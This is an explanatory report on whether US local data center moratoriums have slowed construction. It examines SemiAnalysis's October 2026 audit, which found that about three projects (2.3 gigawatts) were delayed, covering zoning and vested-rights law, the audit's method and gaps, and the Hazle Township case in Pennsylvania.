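# Have local data center bans slowed the US buildout? The October 2026 finding of three delayed projects

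## What a data center moratorium does and where it meets a project

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that more than 300 local moratoriums on data centers in the United States were likely to delay only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026).

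Data centers house the computers behind cloud services and artificial intelligence. The industry measures them by the power they draw, and one gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts, is enough for about a million American homes. A moratorium is a temporary legal pause, usually on accepting or approving new applications to build. The finding of three delayed projects surprised people because moratoriums were multiplying so fast. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counts 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. The titles of two other pieces reflect the general expectation: The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* and Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

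Hundreds of local restrictions can have little effect if they pass too late or don't cover the land where data centers are planned. Judging whether that happened requires knowing how a data center gets built and what a town or county can legally stop.

### The stages of a project

A developer first secures land, often by paying for an option, a contract that reserves a parcel without buying it. The project must then comply with zoning, the local law that divides a town or county into districts and lists what an owner may build in each. If a district's list includes data centers, the land is already zoned for the use and the developer may build "by right", which means officials check the plans against written standards and cannot reject a project that meets them. Some districts allow data centers only by special exception, called a special use or conditional use permit in other places, which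 a local board may refuse or grant with conditions after a hearing. If the list leaves out data centers, the developer has to ask elected officials to rezone the land, which is a political decision.

Meanwhile the developer asks the utility for an interconnection, which involves studying, approving and building the project's link to the power grid. A large campus may need a new substation and stronger transmission lines, so this wait can be the longest. Waiting lists run to 2032 in Virginia, other Southern states and the Midwest, according to Observer's *As Data Center Opposition Grows, America Needs a Better Blueprint* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on an industry report. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) reports a lag of about three years between the establishment of data centers and the completion of the power plants that support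 them. Some developers shorten the wait by generating electricity on site.

Equipment is the other common bottleneck. Analysts at the research firm Sightline Climate named electrical equipment and power as the main constraints on 2026 projects, according to *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026). In a report covered by Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the firm also found that developers who signed contracts for both early were bringing capacity online rapidly.

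In the table below the construction time is Sightline's. The other times are rough and vary a good deal between states.

| Stage | Typical time | Can a local government say no? |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Weeks to months | No, the deal is private |
| Zoning and site plan | Months, or more than a year if neighbors fight it | Yes, except that by-right projects need only meet written standards |
| Power | One year to several | Seldom; the utility and its regulators decide, though a new substation may need local approval |
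| Environmental permits | Months | Usually not; state agencies issue most air and stormwater permits |
| Equipment orders | A year or more for large transformers | No |
| Construction | 12 to 18 months | Only through building and land disturbance permits, which mostly test compliance with codes |
| Switching on | Weeks to months | Only through final inspections and the certificate of occupancy |

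Because the stages overlap, a one-year delay in one of them does not always delay the opening by a year. Suppose a utility promises power in 48 months and construction takes 18, so the developer has to break ground by month 30. If a one-year moratorium pushes the zoning decision from month 12 to month 24, the opening date does not move. But if the utility can deliver power in 30 months, the developer has to break ground in month 12, and the same moratorium delays the opening by a full year. On-site power, which frees a developer from the grid queue, can therefore make a project more sensitive to a local pause.

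The stage a project has reached matters just as much. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, estimated that roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 states was already under construction, while most of what the firm expected for 2028 had not been started. Towns that adopted their first moratorium in the summer of 2026 therefore acted too late to affect most of the buildings due in 2027.

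### What a moratorium freezes and what it leaves alone

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local pauses on data centers and energy projects, defines a development moratorium as a temporary prohibition that preserves the status quo while a government studies a land use and writes rules for it. Without the time limit and the planning, the measure is a permanent ban or an arbitrary freeze, and courts treat it differently.

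Local governments impose moratoria through two kinds of ordinance. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes data centers from the list of permitted uses, and it requires the same notice, hearing and planning review as any other zoning change. A police-power ordinance relies on the general authority to protect health and safety. It is quicker to pass, but a judge may strike it down as a zoning change made without those steps.

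Bommarito read and coded 348 moratorium texts with the help of AI tools. About five in six concerned data centers, and the collection stops in April 2026, before the summer's rush of new moratoria, so the percentages are best read as a guide to how localities draft these measures. About 22 percent of the texts suspend every approval for the land use they cover. Others list particular approvals, including building permits (21 percent), special use permits (11 percent) and rezonings (9 percent). In DeKalb County, Georgia, a 100-day pause in 2025 stopped staff from accepting, granting or denying applications for rezonings, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy, among other approvals, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*.

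Which projects a moratorium affects depends on which permits it freezes. A freeze on rezonings does not affect projects on land that already has the right zoning, such as a Google campus in Michigan, according to Tom's Hardware. A freeze on building permits could still affect these projects.

A county often has no power over the cities inside it, and about 12 percent of Bommarito's texts apply only to unincorporated land. Some texts exempt smaller projects, as Madison, Wisconsin, did for data facilities under 10,000 square feet. Well over half never define a data center, so a developer can argue that its project is something else. During a local pause on permits, a developer can also keep buying land, waiting in the utility's queue and ordering transformers, because none of these requires a local permit.

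The most important limit is the doctrine of vested rights. Once an owner holds a valid permit, and in many states has also spent substantial money relying on it, a later rule change cannot stop the project. States differ on when the right attaches. In Georgia, by Bommarito's account, filing an application before the moratorium may be enough. Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* describes a more typical case in Lyon Township, Michigan, where officials adopted a 180-day pause in May 2026, too late to affect Project Flex, a 1.8-million-square-foot campus that already had its approval.

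Only 23 percent of the texts in Bommarito's collection contain any exemption, and 9 percent exempt projects that already hold building permits or other vested approvals. State law protects vested rights whatever the local ordinance says, so a town that ignores them risks a lawsuit. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer has sued on this ground, saying it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt project relying on a county zoning permit, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

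It is harder to tell whether a moratorium covers applications that have been filed but not yet decided. Some localities let them proceed under the old rules, while DeKalb's wording froze them. Only 7 percent of the moratorium texts address the question, so for many projects the answer depends on state law and on how far the local attorney is willing to go in applying the moratorium.

### Why most are pauses of six to twelve months

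A ban is a permanent prohibition, though headlines often use the word for all of these measures. A few places have adopted one, including Monterey Park, California, where 88 percent of voters approved it, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Most local measures are pauses that give officials time to write development standards, as Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) describes them. The median length in Bommarito's collection is 365 days, and the middle half run from 182 to 365 days. Outliers include Ypsilanti, Michigan, which began with a 60-day pause, and Harvey County, Kansas, which paused data centers until the end of 2028.

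Law explains much of this clustering. The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay when it takes private property, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking, and it let stand pauses of about 32 months around Lake Tahoe. It also warned that a moratorium longer than a year may deserve special skepticism. Many state statutes set their own limit, often one year. California limits the first term to 45 days, requires a four-fifths vote and allows extensions up to two years in total. Extensions can make a pause much longer than its first term, as in DeKalb, where a 100-day moratorium had stretched to about a year by June 2026.

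Michigan's Zoning Enabling Act bars local governments from excluding a land use altogether if suitable land exists and there is a "demonstrated need" for it. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that newcomers to the problem all start by asking, "can't we just say no?" Local governments can still regulate a data center's location, size and noise. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, said that courts have generally accepted pauses of six months to a year. Bommarito is more cautious and reports that no Michigan appellate court has upheld a pause longer than six months. If that is right, the state's one-year pauses remain largely untested on appeal.

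Pennsylvania townships have even less power to impose a moratorium. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the state's supreme court held that the power to zone does not include the power to suspend zoning, so an ordinary moratorium is unlawful. A township can instead declare its zoning ordinance defective, for example because it does not provide for data centers, and take up to 180 days to fix it. During that period the township does not have to consider a landowner's challenge based on the same defect, so the effect is close to that of a short moratorium. A 2026 state law also gives localities leverage by requiring data center developers to get local consent before they can get state permits, according to McGuireWoods.

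Virginia's courts have likewise found that state law does not give local governments the power to impose moratoriums. Loudoun County, the center of the world's largest data center market, therefore changed its permanent rules. In March 2025 it ended by-right approval in key industrial districts and began requiring a special exception, but it kept the old rules for applications accepted before February 2025. The change took more than a year to pass.

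Texas cities can zone, but counties generally cannot, and it is unsettled whether a county may impose a moratorium on some other legal basis. Hill County was the first to adopt one. A developer sued for $100 million, and the commissioners repealed the measure two weeks after adopting it. The developer later dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale, so no judge ruled on whether the county had the authority. Hood County had earlier backed away from a moratorium after a state senator wrote to threaten legal action, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (2026), citing The Texas Tribune. The threat of a suit may therefore be enough to end a Texas county's pause, even if the county would have won in court.

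### What residents object to and what officials do with the time

Residents raise fairly similar objections from place to place. They fear that their electricity bills will rise to pay for new power plants and lines, that cooling will drain local water supplies, that fans and generators will make noise day and night, and that industrial buildings with few permanent jobs will replace farmland. A hyperscale facility, built at the scale of the largest cloud companies, may employ only 50 to 150 people once it opens, by Bommarito's estimate, and large facilities can use 300,000 to 500,000 gallons of water a day. The moratorium texts give similar reasons. About half cite environmental effects, about half cite energy or the grid, about 42 percent cite water, about 42 percent cite land use, and 26 percent cite noise.

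Officials mostly say they need time to study and write rules. Nearly two-thirds of the texts state this intention, and it helps in court, where judges look for evidence that the government used the pause to plan. In Michigan the work begins with the master plan, the long-range document that zoning is based on. Officials then decide which districts suit data centers and set standards for noise, water and electrical capacity. Some of this work is basic. Guidance that Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published in May 2026 includes tips on spotting data center applications vaguely labeled "light industrial", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*.

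A moratorium also gives local governments bargaining power. Developers who want to build when it ends may offer wider setbacks, quieter equipment or money for local infrastructure. In Howell Township, Michigan, one project was withdrawn after the township adopted a six-month moratorium. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide for data center opponents, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to organize and be heard.

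WilmerHale argues that the rules a locality writes during a pause may matter more to developers than the pause itself, because those rules will govern every later project. Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year moratorium with a permanent ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet. Social Circle, Georgia, extended its 90-day pause once, then replaced it with a special use permit requirement. Douglas and Troup counties, also in Georgia, appear to have let their 90-day pauses expire without adopting new rules.

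## The October 2026 audit: method, numbers and limits

Many moratoriums may never have affected a project. To count those that did, SemiAnalysis compared each one with the data centers planned in its area. It published the result as *Everyone Says Datacenter Moratoriums Are Killing the US Buildout. We disagree*. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) lists that article before the firm's October pieces on data centers, and Barkin and colleagues date its argument to September. The count of restrictions also stops in September. The finding is therefore slightly older than its October headlines suggest. It predates Oregon's freeze on air and water permits and leaves out the freeze on state permits that Texas began on September 21.

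### The firm and its customers

SemiAnalysis studies the chip and data center industries. It says it has more than 318,000 newsletter subscribers and advises investment funds, chip factories and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies). Its forecasts of new capacity come from a product it sells separately from the newsletter. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* describes this product as a workbook and dashboard, updated quarterly, with site-by-site figures for more than 6,000 facilities worldwide from 2017 to 2032. It is sold to investors, to hyperscalers that use it to watch competitors, and to chip and equipment vendors that use it to plan production.

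These customers give the firm a strong reason to be accurate, because a client who orders equipment or buys shares on a bad forecast will eventually notice. It is less clear whether they also push the firm toward optimism. Vendors and their shareholders gain when people believe the buildout is on schedule, but an investor may pay as much for early news of a delay. The firm has published bad news about particular sites. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecast first power at an Oracle campus in New Mexico in 2029, while Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

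The firm had also taken a side before the audit. In that same June article, which disputed reports of widespread delays, it listed moratoriums among the causes of needless alarm. Its free articles also advertise its paid model, and a surprising result based on private data makes a good advertisement. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, who co-wrote the audit, runs the model and used to invest in public companies, according to SemiAnalysis' *Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros*. None of this makes the finding wrong, but it makes the missing details more important.

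The firm's reasons for dismissing moratoriums also changed over the summer. In June it argued that they were overwhelmingly in places where developers were building little. Four Indiana counties had adopted moratoriums, but the firm's model included no projects there past the early stages. Maine's legislature had passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. By September the local moratoriums covered about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity, so their location could no longer explain why they had so little effect. The firm now argued that permits or timing protected most of the projects inside the restricted areas.

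### How the firm tested each moratorium

SemiAnalysis tracked more than 400 local measures in 17 states, according to Tom's Hardware. More than 300 of them were enacted moratoriums, including a few permanent zoning bans. The rest were presumably proposals or lapsed measures. Analysts and many AI research agents then checked every active restriction against records of thousands of projects.

Most of the difficulty is in finding and reading those records. A single project can appear in a deed, a rezoning application, an air permit and a utility filing, sometimes under a shell company's name. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that the firm's agents monitor thousands of municipal, county, state and utility websites, some of which still publish scanned documents and handwritten exhibits. The firm also compares the agents' findings with satellite images, visits sites, reads opposition groups' social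 media pages and asks regulators for undigitized documents.

The same article ridicules rival forecasts that people assembled with AI coding tools, although the firm uses AI agents itself. It objects that those tools take press releases at face value, while the firm's agents work from filings. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't show how often the firm's agents misread a filing.

After matching a moratorium to a project, the firm assesses whether the moratorium will change the date on which the project delivers capacity. It counts a delay only if several conditions all hold. The table lists these conditions and the ways a project can avoid being counted as delayed.

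| Condition | How a project escapes |
|---|---|
| The moratorium is in force | Officials have only proposed it, or it has expired |
| It covers the parcel | The site lies outside the boundaries of the town or county that adopted it |
| It covers the use | The text exempts the project or defines data centers too narrowly |
| It freezes an approval that the project still needs | The project has all its permits, is under construction, or sits on land where zoning already allows it |
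| It overlaps the period in which the developer needs that approval | The pause ends before the developer is ready to apply |
| The developer cannot work around it | The developer changes the design or moves to a parcel with fewer approvals |
| Nothing else is already setting the schedule | A lawsuit or a late equipment delivery would hold the project up for just as long |

SpaceX's planned data center in Brownsville, Texas, fails the test's second condition because the city had removed the land from its limits. A Pennsylvania project by the developer NorthPoint meets every condition. The township adopted its pause before NorthPoint applied for a special exception, and local approval slipped into 2027.

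Requiring every condition at once produces low numbers even when each condition is fairly easy to meet. Capacity inside a restricted area has already met the first two conditions, which leaves five. If each of those five held for 60 percent of that capacity, independently of the others, only about 8 percent would meet all five (0.6 to the fifth power). The real conditions are not independent, since a project that already has its permits is also likely to have ordered its equipment. But the example shows how a large area can be under moratorium while little capacity is delayed.

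The test is reasonable for the question the firm asked, since the firm shouldn't count a project as delayed by a moratorium when a missing transformer would have stopped it anyway. But the last condition makes the count depend on other shortages. If a moratorium and a late transformer would each delay a project by a year, the firm counts no delay from the moratorium. Once the transformer problem is solved, the moratorium becomes the obstacle. The number of delays attributed to moratoriums could therefore rise without any new moratoriums, because power and equipment became easier to get.

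### An invented example of a 180-day pause

In this invented example, a county stops accepting applications for special use permits for 180 days, from March 1 until August 28, 2027. Two developers own suitable land there, and both need that permit. Officials take six months to decide on an application, and construction takes 15 months after that.

The first developer is still negotiating with the utility and plans to apply on October 1, 2027. The permit would come in April 2028 and the data center would open in July 2029. The pause ends a month before the developer applies, so the opening date does not change. The project's capacity still counts as exposed because a moratorium was in force in its area during the summer.

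The second developer planned to apply on April 1, 2027, receive the permit in October and open in January 2029. The pause blocks the application until the end of August, which moves the permit to the end of February 2028 and the opening to the end of May 2029. The delay is five months rather than the full 180 days because the pause began a month before the developer planned to apply.

If the second developer's transformers could not arrive in time for an opening before June 2029, whatever the county did, the pause would not delay the opening, and the project would not be in the delayed group under the firm's test.

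The first developer could still be delayed. If the county extends the pause by another 180 days, to February 24, 2028, the October application has to wait almost five months, and the opening slips from July to late November 2029. An analyst could correctly judge the project safe in the summer of 2027, only for it to become a delayed project that autumn without any change to the project itself.

### From 20 gigawatts exposed to 2.3 delayed

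The firm reported its totals separately for local moratoriums and for New York's statewide pause. The New York exposure in the table is the total minus the local figure, so it is approximate.

| Source of the restriction | Planned capacity exposed | Capacity likely to be delayed | Share delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratoriums | About 20 GW | About 1.5 GW | 7.5% |
| New York's state pause | About 1 GW | About 0.8 GW | Probably most of it |
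| Total | About 21 GW | About 2.3 GW | 11% |

The headline number of three projects corresponds to the last row. Tom's Hardware reports that the three projects total about 2.3 gigawatts, including the 0.8 gigawatts from New York. At least one of the three must therefore have been delayed by the state, which leaves at most two for the local moratoriums. The popular claim that 300 local bans delayed three projects overstates the effect of the local bans. When Barkin and colleagues restated the result in November, they gave only the local figures, 1.5 gigawatts out of roughly 20.

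Local pauses delay about one-thirteenth of the capacity exposed to them. The share for New York's statewide pause is less certain, because the state's exposed capacity is the difference between two rounded figures. Even if that capacity is nearly 2 gigawatts, the most that rounding allows, the pause delays about 40 percent of it, more than five times the local rate. One state is too little to generalize from, but the difference makes sense, because a developer can avoid a township's pause by choosing a parcel across the boundary and can't avoid a statewide pause that way.

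The number of moratoriums is a poor guide to how much delay they cause. Michigan has 45 of the enacted measures, up to 15 percent of the national total, but the firm found effectively no planned capacity exposed to them. Almost all of the local delay must come from one or two places where a pause coincided with a large project that still needed approval.

The 2.3-gigawatt total is also sensitive to a single error, because it comes from three projects averaging almost 0.8 gigawatts each. If the firm had missed one 1-gigawatt campus, the correct total would be more than 40 percent higher. If it had wrongly included one of the local projects, the local figure might fall by half. The finding is robust only in its order of magnitude, a few gigawatts rather than 10 or 20.

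The firm judged these projects likely to be delayed, which is a forecast, since none of the opening dates has passed. It did not find that the projects were dead, and NorthPoint, for one, is still pursuing its approval.

### What the 38 gigawatts measure

The firm compared the 2.3 gigawatts with the 38 gigawatts of IT capacity it expects in the United States in 2027. IT capacity is the power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other overhead. Buildings for about 22 gigawatts were going up, and developers had mostly financed the other 16 gigawatts and were preparing the sites. None of it was finished, so the 38 gigawatts must be new capacity rather than the total installed by 2027. The firm expected the 2027 figure to be more than double that of 2026, which puts 2026 below 19 gigawatts.

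The 2.3 gigawatts include all the planned capacity in restricted areas, some of which was never due in 2027. NorthPoint's project, for example, cannot get local approval before 2027, and construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, so it would probably open in 2028 or later. The 38 gigawatts due in 2027 exclude any project that a moratorium has already pushed to a later year, because the firm moves delayed projects to the year in which it now expects them. Dividing 2.3 by 38 gives 6 percent, but for these reasons that is not the share of 2027 capacity that moratoriums have delayed.

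The comparison therefore shows only that the delayed capacity is small next to a single year of construction. The firm has not published how much of that capacity would have opened in 2027 without the moratoriums, so the true share of 2027 capacity lost can't be calculated. Even if all 2.3 gigawatts in the audit had been due that year, the total without moratoriums would have been 40.3 gigawatts, and the loss just under 6 percent. The real figure is probably well below that.

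About two weeks after the audit drew attention, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that more than 50 gigawatts would be added worldwide in 2027. Together with the smaller US figure, this implies that the United States will account for roughly three-quarters of the world's new capacity that year.

Barkin and colleagues give state figures that are consistent with the national one. They expect 33.8 gigawatts in the top 20 states, which leaves about 4 gigawatts for all the others. Three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts, or about 25, is already under construction. That is slightly more than the 22 gigawatts in the audit, perhaps because more projects had broken ground by November or because "vertical construction" is a narrower category.

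Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, called a SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 gigawatts for 2027 too aggressive and guessed that only about 25 would get built. The 43 gigawatts match neither the US forecast nor the global one, and may come from an earlier version or a different region. SemiAnalysis replied by pointing to 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, which together are due to add more than 24 gigawatts in 2027. This is good evidence that a lot of capacity is coming, but it doesn't settle whether the total will be 38 gigawatts or somewhat less.

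### Which projects enter the forecast

A moratorium can only delay a project in the forecast if the firm put the project there to begin with. The firm deliberately keeps most announced projects out of its near-term numbers. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a project generally leaves the riskiest phase once the developer has secured at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

- Land, through a purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long-term lease, an exclusivity agreement or control by a related company.
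- Power, through a grid connection or the purchase of on-site generation.
- Permits, including construction approvals and, where the project generates its own electricity, air permits.

The firm also looks for orders of equipment with long delivery times, which require deposits. It places early-stage projects in 2028 or later, or leaves them out if they seem unlikely to happen.

Announcing a data center costs very little. In April 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of large new connections, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis classed 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand from data centers that nobody was likely to build. A forecast that included such projects would be useless, and we would learn little about the buildout by counting their cancellations.

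But the rule also determines which delays the audit can detect. A developer with land, power and permits is safe from most moratoriums because it already has its permits. A developer with land and permits but no power is waiting for the utility, so a local pause rarely matters. A developer with only land is the most likely to need a rezoning and be denied it, but the firm treats that project as early-stage. That leaves mainly projects with land and power but no permits that can both appear in the near-term forecast and be delayed by a moratorium. The low number of delays is partly due to how narrow this group is.

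Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer announces a 1-gigawatt campus for 2027 but has only an option on farmland and no power contract. The county adopts a moratorium and the developer gives up. Residents and local newspapers would reasonably say that the moratorium stopped a gigawatt of capacity. SemiAnalysis would have expected the campus in 2028 at the earliest, or never, so its 2027 forecast would not change. Both accounts can be accurate, because the residents compare the outcome with the developer's announcement and the firm compares it with its own forecast.

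SemiAnalysis argues more broadly that its forecast "barely moved over the last 12 months" while the moratoriums multiplied. Some of that stability follows from its rule of leaving out vulnerable projects, since the forecast won't fall when officials block them. The total can also hold steady despite delays if new projects replace the delayed ones. The model grew from more than 5,000 facilities in August to more than 6,000 by November, although many of the additions may be outside the United States.

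The forecast may since have become less steady. In mid-November, SemiAnalysis cut its estimate of global spending on AI chips in 2030, partly because of delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data center capacity, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). That is two and a half times the capacity the audit found delayed. The causes are unclear and may have little to do with moratoriums, but the delays show that the firm's view of US construction can change noticeably within two months.

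### What the firm has not disclosed or measured

The audit's largest gap is the length of the delays, which its 2.3-gigawatt total doesn't reflect. A gigawatt delayed by three months counts the same as one delayed by three years. If all three projects slip by six months, the loss equals 1.15 gigawatts of capacity being unavailable for a year. If they slip by two years, the loss is four times as large. The difference would matter a good deal to the companies waiting for the computers.

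The firm has also not published the full list of projects. With a list of the exposed sites, an outsider could look up each parcel, read the ordinance and check the verdict. Only a few sites are public, and the firm chose them as illustrations. Knuhtsen and colleagues say of their methods that "the full stack is not disclosed publicly". That is understandable for a company that sells the data, but it means readers have to take most of the result on trust.

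There is also no error rate for the matching. Mistakes among the projects judged safe matter most because those projects are so numerous. The firm judged about 18.5 of the 20 gigawatts under local moratoriums to be safe. If 5 percent of that capacity turns out to be late, the local delay rises from 1.5 to about 2.4 gigawatts. But for the overall delay to reach 10 gigawatts, the firm would have to be wrong about more than 40 percent of the capacity it judged safe. Errors on that scale seem unlikely for a firm that follows individual sites this closely.

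An outside estimate is consistent with the audit's finding. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that pauses will delay about 1 gigawatt nationwide, provided that Texas, which lifted its permit freeze on November 17, does not impose another. Rystad makes its own forecast and has its own commercial clients, so the agreement lends the finding some support, though the two firms may define a delay differently.

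Extensions are a more serious source of uncertainty. Barkin and colleagues explain that most of the exposed capacity avoided delay because it either already had legal protection or did not need the frozen approval until after the pause was due to expire. Legal protection lasts, but local governments often change expiry dates, as DeKalb County did when it extended its 100-day pause to about a year. The firm has not said how the 18.5 gigawatts divide between the two groups. The finding should hold up well if most of that capacity is legally protected, but if most of it depends on pauses ending on time, many extensions in 2027 could delay several gigawatts that the firm counted as safe.

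The firm wrote that moratoriums "COULD delay the buildout", but only if they became much more widespread and restrictive. Eliahou Ontiveros said on the firm's podcast that they would worry about a strict state moratorium if it blocked even projects that generate their own power. Headlines about the audit used the phrase "much more bark than bite", which the firm quoted from Archie Hall of The Economist. Hall applied the phrase only to the present.

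Finally, the audit covers only moratoriums, which are one form of local opposition. Without a moratorium, officials can still refuse a rezoning, residents can sue, and a contested hearing can add months to a permit. Permit problems, a missing gas pipeline and organized opposition delayed the Oracle campus in New Mexico by about two years, but a count of moratoriums would not include that delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that developers also withdraw proposals before a formal vote and take them to a friendlier county, which spares them a public rejection that opponents elsewhere could cite. A proposal withdrawn that early has usually not entered the forecast, so the firm has no delivery date from which to measure a delay.

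## Records of individual sites: where a local moratorium delayed a project and where it did not

SemiAnalysis named only a few of the sites behind its audit, but local newspapers, courts and state agencies have documented most of those. Their accounts largely support the firm's explanation of why moratoriums fail to delay projects. Some projects already had approval when the pause began, and others stood on land it did not cover. The firm gave a Pennsylvania campus as an example of a real delay. The pause there did hinder the developer, but the township had refused the project seven months earlier, and that refusal probably caused a longer delay.

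The table lists the sites for which local sources give a size and a stage.

| Site | Size | Local restriction | Stage when the restriction began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hazelnut, Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | 15 buildings, about 1,300 acres | 180-day pause from June 8, 2026 | Township had refused the plans; no special exception application yet | Delayed |
| Crane campus, Pierce Township, Ohio | 300 MW | Pause until May 31, 2027 | Proposal without zoning approval | Unresolved; trustees want a ban |
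| Project Flex, Lyon Township, Michigan | 1.8 million square feet | 180-day pause from May 2026 | Approved | Not delayed by the pause |
| SpaceX, near Brownsville, Texas | $24 billion, 444 acres | 90-day pause from November 5, 2026 | Outside the city limits | Not delayed by the pause |
| Five proposals in Seattle's utility area | Up to 369 MW | One-year pause adopted in mid-2026 | No formal request for power | Two withdrawn before the pause; no opening dates to delay |
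| East Whiteland, Pennsylvania | 1.6 million square feet | Zoning rewrite announced in spring 2026 | Approved, with an expansion under review | Developers preparing the site |
| Route 22, Bethlehem, Pennsylvania | 120 MW | Ban in the site's district, October 2026 | Application filed | Approved |

### Project Hazelnut

Project Hazelnut fits the description of the audit's NorthPoint example, although Tom's Hardware names neither the township nor the campus. Pennsylvania lists NorthPoint as the sponsor of the campus, which is mostly in Hazle Township, in the northeast of the state. NorthPoint needed a special exception there, and the township adopted its pause before the company applied.

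NorthPoint would build on 616 acres of former strip-mining land and leave another 684 undeveloped, according to WVIA News' *Residents raise questions as developer describes Hazle Twp. data center plans* (2026). Amazon Web Services is the intended user. SemiAnalysis can have counted at most about 1.5 gigawatts of delayed capacity at the site, because that is the audit's total for all local moratoriums.

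The developer had fallen behind well before the pause. When it asked Luzerne County for a tax break, it expected its first building permits by January 31, 2026, and its last a year later, according to The Sunday Dispatch's *Luzerne County real estate tax break requested for 15-building data center*. In November 2025 the township's supervisors voted 3-0 to reject its land development plans, according to Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025). Food & Water Watch campaigns against data centers, but WVIA News also reports the vote.

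NorthPoint appealed and kept working on its state permits. When the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection held a public hearing on the project on February 17, 2026, two permits were still pending, one for work affecting streams and wetlands and one for stormwater from construction. So even if the supervisors had approved the plans in November, NorthPoint would probably have missed its January date.

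In late May a Luzerne County judge upheld the refusal, ruling that the project had to go to the township's zoning hearing board as a special exception, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*. On June 8 the supervisors declared parts of their own zoning ordinance invalid because it did not address data centers. That vote began a "curative amendment", Pennsylvania's 180-day substitute for a moratorium, and the township stopped considering new data center applications, as Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Pauses Data Center Development for Six Months* (2026) explains. NorthPoint had not yet applied for the special exception, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Hazle Township Made Concentrated Power Wait*, an opinion piece that supports the pause.

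NorthPoint therefore had less than two weeks to apply between the ruling and the pause. Applying in that time might have protected it, judging by a case elsewhere in the state. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials in East Whiteland, near Philadelphia, turned to the same procedure in the spring, but it did not affect a data center expansion already before the township's supervisors. In June a judge dismissed residents' challenges to the original project, whose approvals dated from 2018 and 2024, and the developers were preparing the site for construction, the newspaper reported.

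In October 2026, Bethlehem's city council banned data centers in an industrial district rather than pausing them, but the ban did not block a 120-megawatt building there for which a developer had already filed plans. Smith reports in *Bethlehem Planning Commission approves Route 22 data center plan 5-0* that the commission approved the plans 5-0. About 30 people spoke against the project and nobody spoke for it. The commission's lawyer told members that their job was to apply the city's rules, which in this case were those in force when the developer filed.

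### What Hazle Township did with its 180 days

NorthPoint took its case to the Commonwealth Court, a state appeals court, and raised its offer to the township. It had proposed a $30 million fund in May. Its later package totaled $165 million, including $10,000 for each eligible household once the first building receives its occupancy certificate, according to The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal*. The larger offer followed both the court defeat and the pause, so it can't be attributed to the pause alone. Some residents called the payments a bribe, according to International Business Times UK's *Pennsylvania AI Data Centre Firm Offers Eligible Households $10,000 if Project Opens*.

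The township spent the autumn drafting rules. The planning commission was due to discuss them on October 20 but postponed because members needed more time to read the draft. The draft required a special exception for any data center in the I-1 industrial district and kept the buildings at least 1,250 feet from residential districts, according to Times Leader's *Hazle Twp. data center ordinance meeting rescheduled to Thursday*. A later, much more permissive version allowed data centers in the same district by right and cut the distance to 500 feet, as Times Leader's *Hazle Twp. residents debate proposed data center ordinance* reports. Luzerne County's model ordinance recommends 2,000 feet.

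Many of the residents who spoke asked the township to restore the special exception. The 180 days ended on Saturday, December 5, 2026, and the supervisors had until Monday, December 7, to adopt an ordinance.

The choice between the two drafts could matter more to NorthPoint than the six months it lost. If the supervisors adopt the by-right version and the campus lies in the I-1 district, the pause that residents welcomed as a victory will have removed NorthPoint's largest legal obstacle, which is the need to persuade the zoning hearing board. NorthPoint would still need approval of its land development plans, but officials would have to judge those against written standards.

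### How much of the delay the pause caused

Measuring the pause's effect requires guessing what NorthPoint would have done without it. If the company had applied for its special exception on July 1, 2026, and the board had taken six months to grant it, approval would have come at the start of January 2027. With the pause, the earliest filing date is about December 8, and the same six-month review would lead to approval in early June 2027, a delay of a little over five months.

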